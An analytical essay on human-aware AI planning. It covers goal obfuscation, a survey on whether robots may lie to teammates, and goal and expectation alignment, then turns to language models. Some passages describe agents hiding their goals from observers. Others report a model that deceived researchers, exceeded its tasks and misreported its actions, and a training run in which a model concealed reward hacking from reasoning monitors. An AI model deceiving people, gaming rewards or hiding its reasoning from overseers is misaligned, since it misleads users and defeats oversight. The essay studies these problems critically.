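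An adversary with a copy of the planner could run it for each goal and see which goal reproduces the observed behaviour. To prevent this, the agent can choose one of the k goals at random, plan for it, then find a plan for its real goal that looks the same to the observer. If the goals are independent, the adversary's chance of identifying the real one is at most 1/k. The book uses "deception" only for making a false goal look more likely than the true one. This is hard to keep up when the observer sees every move, because the true goal becomes the most likely once the robot is close enough to it.

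Obfuscation has legitimate uses. Kulkarni and colleagues mention military planning and protection against eavesdroppers who work out passwords from keystroke timing. But the designer decides who counts as an adversary, and the same algorithm would hide a robot's goal from its own user.

### What 147 people thought

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) examined whether people would accept such behaviour. They recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and asked them to imagine two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. Of these, 49 imagined working with a human, 48 imagined working with a robot, and 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards a human teammate. Everyone rated the same behaviours on a five-point scale, first as described and then assuming the teammate would probably find out.

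| Scenario | Behaviour | Response | If the teammate would find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Falsely report that an area is clear, to steer the teammate elsewhere | Two opposed camps in every group | Little change |
| White lie | Say that a door is blocked instead of listing all the rubble | Mostly favourable; about 60% in favour when the teammate is a robot | Support remains only when the teammate is a robot |
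| Blocking a path | Force the teammate to open a door for which one has no key | Mixed between humans; about 60% in favour when the teammate is a robot | Support falls, but is still highest when the teammate is a robot |

Across all the scenarios, people tended to be clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. When the teammate was human, the results were almost identical for human and robot deceivers. Only having a robot as the teammate made a noticeable difference, raising overall support for deception by about 10 percentage points.

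Chakraborti and colleagues report in the 2018 planning paper that participants were "generally positive" towards lying for the greater good, but reluctant if they would be caught, unless the victim was a robot. Even with that important qualification, the summary is too favourable, because participants split into two opposed camps and the majorities for most behaviours include neutral answers along with positive ones. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) goes further and reports a positive public attitude to AI lying for the greater good, although the strongest support was for people lying to robots.

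The study also has the usual limits of a hypothetical online survey. Participants earned $1, nobody's safety was at stake, and none of them experienced being misled by a robot they relied on. With 48 people in a group, a figure of 60% would have a margin of error of about 14 points even if the group were a random sample of the public. The wording may also have raised support. Participants rated statements that presuppose a benefit, such as "It is fine to provide this untrue information since it achieves greater teaming performance". The statement about blocking a path also includes the phrase "untrue information", although nobody in that scenario says anything.

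### Whether a robot should be allowed to lie

The main argument for permitting lies is that they can help the team. A rescue robot with a poor radio link may be able to send only a short message, and lives may depend on that message. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the robot with a doctor, who also knows more than the person in their care. The Hippocratic *Decorum* tells doctors to conceal most things from patients, on the grounds that many have got worse after hearing about their condition.

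The benefit of lying is small in the paper's own examples, though. Lying to Dave saves one correction. *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019), the published version of the study, acknowledges that the searcher in the belief-shaping scenario could have sent correct information, and that the lie might just be shorter. But a short explanation can also be true. The survey also asked about a true summary that the person or robot hadn't used when planning: the left and right blocks of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. This summary is about as short as the lie about the door. Only 15% of the first group objected to it, and support was higher still in the other two groups.

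The authors' main argument against lying is that it erodes trust. A placebo works only while patients trust their doctors, and patients lose that trust as the practice becomes known. The 2019 paper applies this to robots because most people will deal with them over long periods. Model reconciliation is especially vulnerable because even a true explanation works only if the human believes it. For example, a commander who has caught the robot lying may ignore a correct warning about rubble.

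Consent is another difficulty. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a British court held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1–2% risk of paralysis, and the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get people's consent in advance, and should show that any deception brings benefits over repeated interactions. But someone who has agreed to let the robot lie has a reason to doubt everything it tells her, including its true explanations.

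The robot would also have to predict how people will act on a false belief. For example, Dave might later direct a rescue team away from a usable door. To predict that, the robot would have to rely on its model of the human, M^H_r, which is the model whose errors it is least able to detect.

### Whether deception has to be programmed

Chakraborti and Kambhampati maintain that this kind of deceptive behaviour "has to be explicitly programmed". Kambhampati concluded from this in the ASU News article that, because people make AI systems, "we can control when they can and cannot fabricate".

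A hand-written planner generally won't deceive people unless someone programs it to. The code that generates candidate explanations considers only true corrections, and a programmer would have to rewrite it to include false ones. Chakraborti and Kambhampati allow one exception, which is that minimal explanations leave out facts. Their pool story suggests another, that an ordinary explicable planner will mislead people if its goal differs from the one they assume. This can happen if someone enters the wrong goal.

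A large language model, by contrast, learns its behaviour from data and feedback, and it has no explicit M^R to which a programmer could restrict its statements. If its training rewards explanations that people find convincing, the objective is close to the persuasion process, and a convincing falsehood can earn the reward too.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that unwanted deception occurs. The company cancelled the model's planned October 2026 release after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards (*OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*,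 The News International, 2026). Jain also said that it did worse than its predecessor in evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and reporting its own actions (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Kanchwala, 2026).

Misreporting one's own actions is close to what the framework calls a false explanation. The three articles all draw on the Journal's report and don't establish how often the model deceived anyone or why. But OpenAI plainly didn't want this behaviour, since it led the company to give up a product launch. Developers therefore have weaker control over trained models than Kambhampati described. They can test for deception and withhold a model that shows it, but they can't rule it out by choosing not to program it.

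## What the framework says about AI alignment

Value alignment is the problem of making an agent pursue what its users want when the objective they stated may be wrong. A robot that lies to its team sounds like an example, but Chakraborti and Kambhampati argued in 2018 that manipulation "for the greater good" is largely a separate problem. Their reasoning has three steps:

- Value alignment deals with bad behaviour that arises because someone misspecified or misunderstood the objective.
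- A robot that models its teammates' beliefs, and knows more or computes faster than they do, can find ways to manipulate them that help the team.
- It can do this while pursuing exactly the goal the team gave it.

They conclude that better algorithms won't solve the problem, and that people have to decide together what they will accept from machines.

The third step is the weak one, because it treats a precise goal as a correct one. Suppose the goal is to search every room as fast as possible, but the team members also don't want anyone to lie to them. The goal is precise, but it leaves out something they care about. A robot that lies to save time is exploiting a misspecified objective, which is what value alignment is about.

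The argument is stronger when the person who sets the goal approves of manipulation, as one of the two camps in the 147-person survey did. A team leader from that camp could intentionally give the robot a goal that permits misleading people. The person wronged is then the teammate, who may have to take a less efficient route because the robot has blocked her path, and aligning the robot with its leader does not help her. In discussing value alignment, Chakraborti and Kambhampati similarly point out that most real situations involve several people with conflicting values, and that a company may build a product to maximise its own profit at the customer's expense.

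Even in this case, they go too far in dismissing algorithms. The rule that every correction must agree with M^R is part of an algorithm, and it blocks false explanations whatever the leader wants.

### How a wrong picture of the agent produces a wrong goal

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, connected the framework to value alignment more directly. Before giving a robot a goal, a person uses M^R_h to imagine what the robot will do with it. If M^R_h is wrong, she can choose the wrong goal even though she knows what outcome she wants.

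Most earlier work on value alignment focused on how hard it is to write reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour numerically. To show that the problem doesn't depend on rewards, Mechergui and Sreedharan used classical planning, where a goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end. Let G^H be the goal the user states and G* her true goal. G^H is misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves G^H in the robot's model but doesn't achieve G*.

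In the paper's example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's easiest plan uses the nearest tea leaves, the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. She wanted good tea but didn't say so. Asking her "Is that all you want?" is unlikely to help, because people leave out whatever they can't imagine being otherwise. She would never think to specify that the tea must contain water, for example. The robot has to ask about particular facts, and there may be a great many.

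Fortunately, the user also suggests a plan: fetch the ladder, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, which she doesn't know, so it can't follow the plan. But it can use the plan as evidence of what she wants:

1. The robot simulates her plan in M^R_h. The final state must include everything in G*, since she believes the plan would give her what she wants.
2. If the robot can achieve all the facts in that state in its own way, it does so without asking anything.
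3. Otherwise, it ranks the facts by how useful it would be to ask about each one.
4. It asks about them in order until it has a plan that achieves every fact she has confirmed and every fact it hasn't asked about, or until it learns that she wants something it can't achieve.

The ranking depends partly on how well each fact explains her plan. The probability that a fact f belongs to her goal is proportional to exp(−β × |C(π^H) − C(π_f)|), where π^H is her plan, π_f is the lowest-cost plan in M^R_h for the stated goal plus f, and β reflects how rationally she plans. Making tea from the leaves at the bottom of the cupboard doesn't require a ladder, so a wish for good leaves would explain the extra steps in her plan. A wish to see the robot use the ladder would also explain them, but the robot can't satisfy that wish, so it has to ask her about it. Once she says that the ladder doesn't matter,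 the robot can get the good leaves another way. Over ten runs of this example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 out of 8 possible questions.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems from five domains. They removed one fact from each goal to create the stated goal, and randomly deleted preconditions and effects from the robot's model to create M^R_h. No people took part, and the program answered the robot's questions by looking up the full goal.

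The robot needed no questions on 13 of the problems. On the other 12, its average question counts total 121, compared with 192 for a robot that asks about every fact. The reduction was small in BlocksWorld (7.3 questions instead of 8 on one problem) and larger elsewhere (29.3 instead of 55 on a rover problem). All 13 successes without questions come from step 2, so they show the value of knowing M^R_h, not of ranking the questions well.

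The experiment also tested only simulated users who overestimate the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan deleted only preconditions and those effects that make facts false, so actions were always easier in M^R_h than in reality. Underestimating the robot can be dangerous too, because people don't forbid what they think it can't do.

### From goals to reward functions

Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment* (2024) extended the idea to reward functions and to actions with uncertain outcomes. The agent now chooses a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. In their account, the user has expectations about which states the agent will visit, and she writes a reward function that she thinks will fulfil them.

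Each expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1 that limits how often the agent visits those states. For example, ({on the table}, =, 0) means that the robot must never be on the table. The definition of a misspecified objective then has two parts:

- A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy the user thinks the agent might choose would meet all her expectations in M^R_h.
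- A human-sufficient reward function is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the agent's own model violates at least one of her expectations there.

On this definition, nobody can tell from a reward function alone whether it is misspecified, because that also depends on both models and the user's expectations. The definition can also cover the earlier lying-robot case. If a state includes what the teammate believes, "never make her believe something false" is an expectation like any other, and a robot rewarded only for speed can violate it.

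Mechergui and Sreedharan then argue that there may be no "true" reward function for the agent to discover. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor mistakes each for the other. Any reward function she accepts will favour the switch she thinks is safe, which leads the agent to the unsafe state. She would reject a reward function that led it to the safe state.

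This example depends on the paper attaching rewards to actions taken in states. The agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so the supervisor can reward only the pressing of a switch. If she could reward reaching the safe state, the same reward function would work in both models. The example therefore shows that rewarding the means instead of the end is risky, not that a shared reward function is impossible in general. But people do often reward the means, by building their own idea of the solution into the reward.

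The 2024 algorithm handles expectations about which states the agent must visit and which it must avoid. It assumes that the user's reward function works as she intends in M^R_h, so every optimal policy in that model visits all the states she wants visited and none of those she wants avoided. States that no optimal policy visits may therefore be forbidden, and states that every optimal policy visits may be goals. The agent looks for a policy in its own model that avoids all the possible forbidden states and visits all the possible goals. If there isn't one, it asks her about the states that cause the conflict.

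The tests used five kinds of grid world, including mazes and connected rooms, with up to 144 cells. In each, M^R_h contained mistakes, such as wrong positions for obstacles. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and the slowest set of problems took under four minutes on average. An existing method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. A version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward function as evidence of a true one, was much faster but violated an average of 0.9 to 6 expectations.

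That second comparison is uneven. Mechergui and Sreedharan simplified inverse reward design by leaving out its main inference step. The simplified version also couldn't ask questions, while their own method could and received correct answers from the program. The new method's perfect record also follows from its assumptions, including a correct M^R_h. If the robot wrongly believes that the user expects it to cross a flower bed, it will conclude that this is allowed and may drive across without asking. Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan argue in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) that studies with people are the most reliable test of a human-aware system, but neither alignment paper includes such a study.

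### Who should correct whom

*Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) describes explanation as helping the human bring M^R_h closer to M^R. This is appropriate when the human and robot disagree about whether a corridor is blocked and the robot has seen the rubble. But the human is usually the authority on the goal, so if they disagree about that, the robot should change its model.

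Model reconciliation treats the goal as part of M^R, so it doesn't make this distinction. Suppose the user asks why the robot is using the poor leaves, and it replies that its goal is to make any cup of tea. The reply is consistent with M^R and makes the plan optimal in her corrected model, so it counts as a complete explanation, even though she still gets bad tea. The explanation is useful only if she can respond by changing the robot's goal, a step that the basic formulation doesn't include.

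Goal alignment has the opposite problem. The robot uses the user's false belief about the ladder to interpret her request but doesn't correct that belief, so she may rely on it again when she next gives the robot a task. A robot that learned her goal and told her it can't climb would avoid both problems.

The three models can't fully describe this exchange, because none of them represents the task as it really is. Zahedi and colleagues add the true task, M*, which neither party knows, and describe six models that the two parties hold. Applied to the tea example, their framework looks like this:

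| Model | What it describes | Contents in the tea example |
|---|---|---|
| M* | The true task | Good tea, from a robot that can't climb |
| M*_h | The human's view of the task | Good tea, from a robot that can climb |
| M*_r | The robot's view of the task | Any tea, from a robot that can't climb |
| M^H | The human's view of herself | She wants good tea |
| M^R | The robot's view of itself | It has to make any tea and can't climb |
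| M^R_h | The human's view of the robot | It will make good tea and can climb |
| M^H_r | The robot's view of the human | She wants any tea |

In the table, the human is right about the tea and the robot is right about the ladder, so moving either side's whole model towards the other's would replace a true belief with a false one. With only the three original models, M^R has to serve as the standard of truth, even when it contains the wrong goal.

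The human's view of the task, M*_h, matters separately from M^R_h. Once the robot has explained itself, she knows it is trying to make any tea, but she can still think it should make good tea. Whether she does may depend on how much she trusts the robot. Zahedi and colleagues point out that a person with little trust may conclude that the robot has misunderstood the task, while one with too much may accept information she should have rejected. They found very few systems in which both sides could inform each other, and most of these were decision aids that left the final choice to a human.

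### Language models have no written M^R

A large language model has no explicit M^R to check its explanations against, but Tulli and colleagues use "model" loosely enough to include such systems. They use the term as a convenient way to discuss how an agent behaves, without claiming anything about what happens inside the agent.

In that sense, much of the account of misspecified objectives carries over to language models. Someone writing a prompt imagines how the language model will respond, and can ask for the wrong thing if she misjudges it. Tulli and colleagues also note that a supervisor's feedback depends mainly on M^R_h, so people who misunderstand the language model they are training may reward the wrong behaviour. But the check on honesty doesn't carry over, because a loose description of behaviour can't show whether an explanation is true.

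Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, discuss a method that uses a learned predictor instead of an explicit M^R_h. The predictor estimates whether a user will find a step explicable once she has received certain information, and the robot uses these estimates to decide what to tell her. They warn that such explanations may no longer be true, but only "whatever users find to be satisfying".

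The warning seems too strong for that method, because the information still comes from the robot's own model. The robot can choose which facts to share, but it has no reason to invent them. The warning fits language models better, because they have no written M^R to supply the facts.

A language model could also predict how a robot's behaviour will look to people. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, study this ability for explicable, legible, predictable and obfuscated behaviour. They note that producing such behaviour requires both a model of what the human believes and the ability to reason with it. Their subtitle, "An Illusion?", suggests caution about whether language models really have these abilities, but models have improved so much since the paper appeared in January 2024 that current ones need new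 tests. A good test would change what the observer knows while keeping the robot's behaviour the same. For example, the detour around the rubble should become explicable once the commander has the new map. A model that gives the same answer in both cases is judging the route without considering how the commander would see it.

Developers have partial substitutes for M^R. They can compare a language model's claim that it ran a test with a log of its actions. They can also plant a hint in a question and see whether the model reports using it. Overseers also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, looking for signs of misbehaviour.

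Training can spoil this last substitute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google measured the effect on reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

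In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, talk of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

The result resembles what the 2020 survey warned about, though Google doesn't make the comparison with human-aware planning. The pressure made the reasoning look better to an overseer without improving the behaviour. In the framework's terms, M^R_h moved further from the truth, although nobody had programmed the model to deceive. The parallel is loose, because the model was writing out its reasoning rather than explaining a plan to a user, and nothing in the run searched for a persuasive falsehood. Future models may not need such pressure to hide what they are doing. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro,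 an earlier Google model, was already very good at controlling what its written reasoning contained. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.
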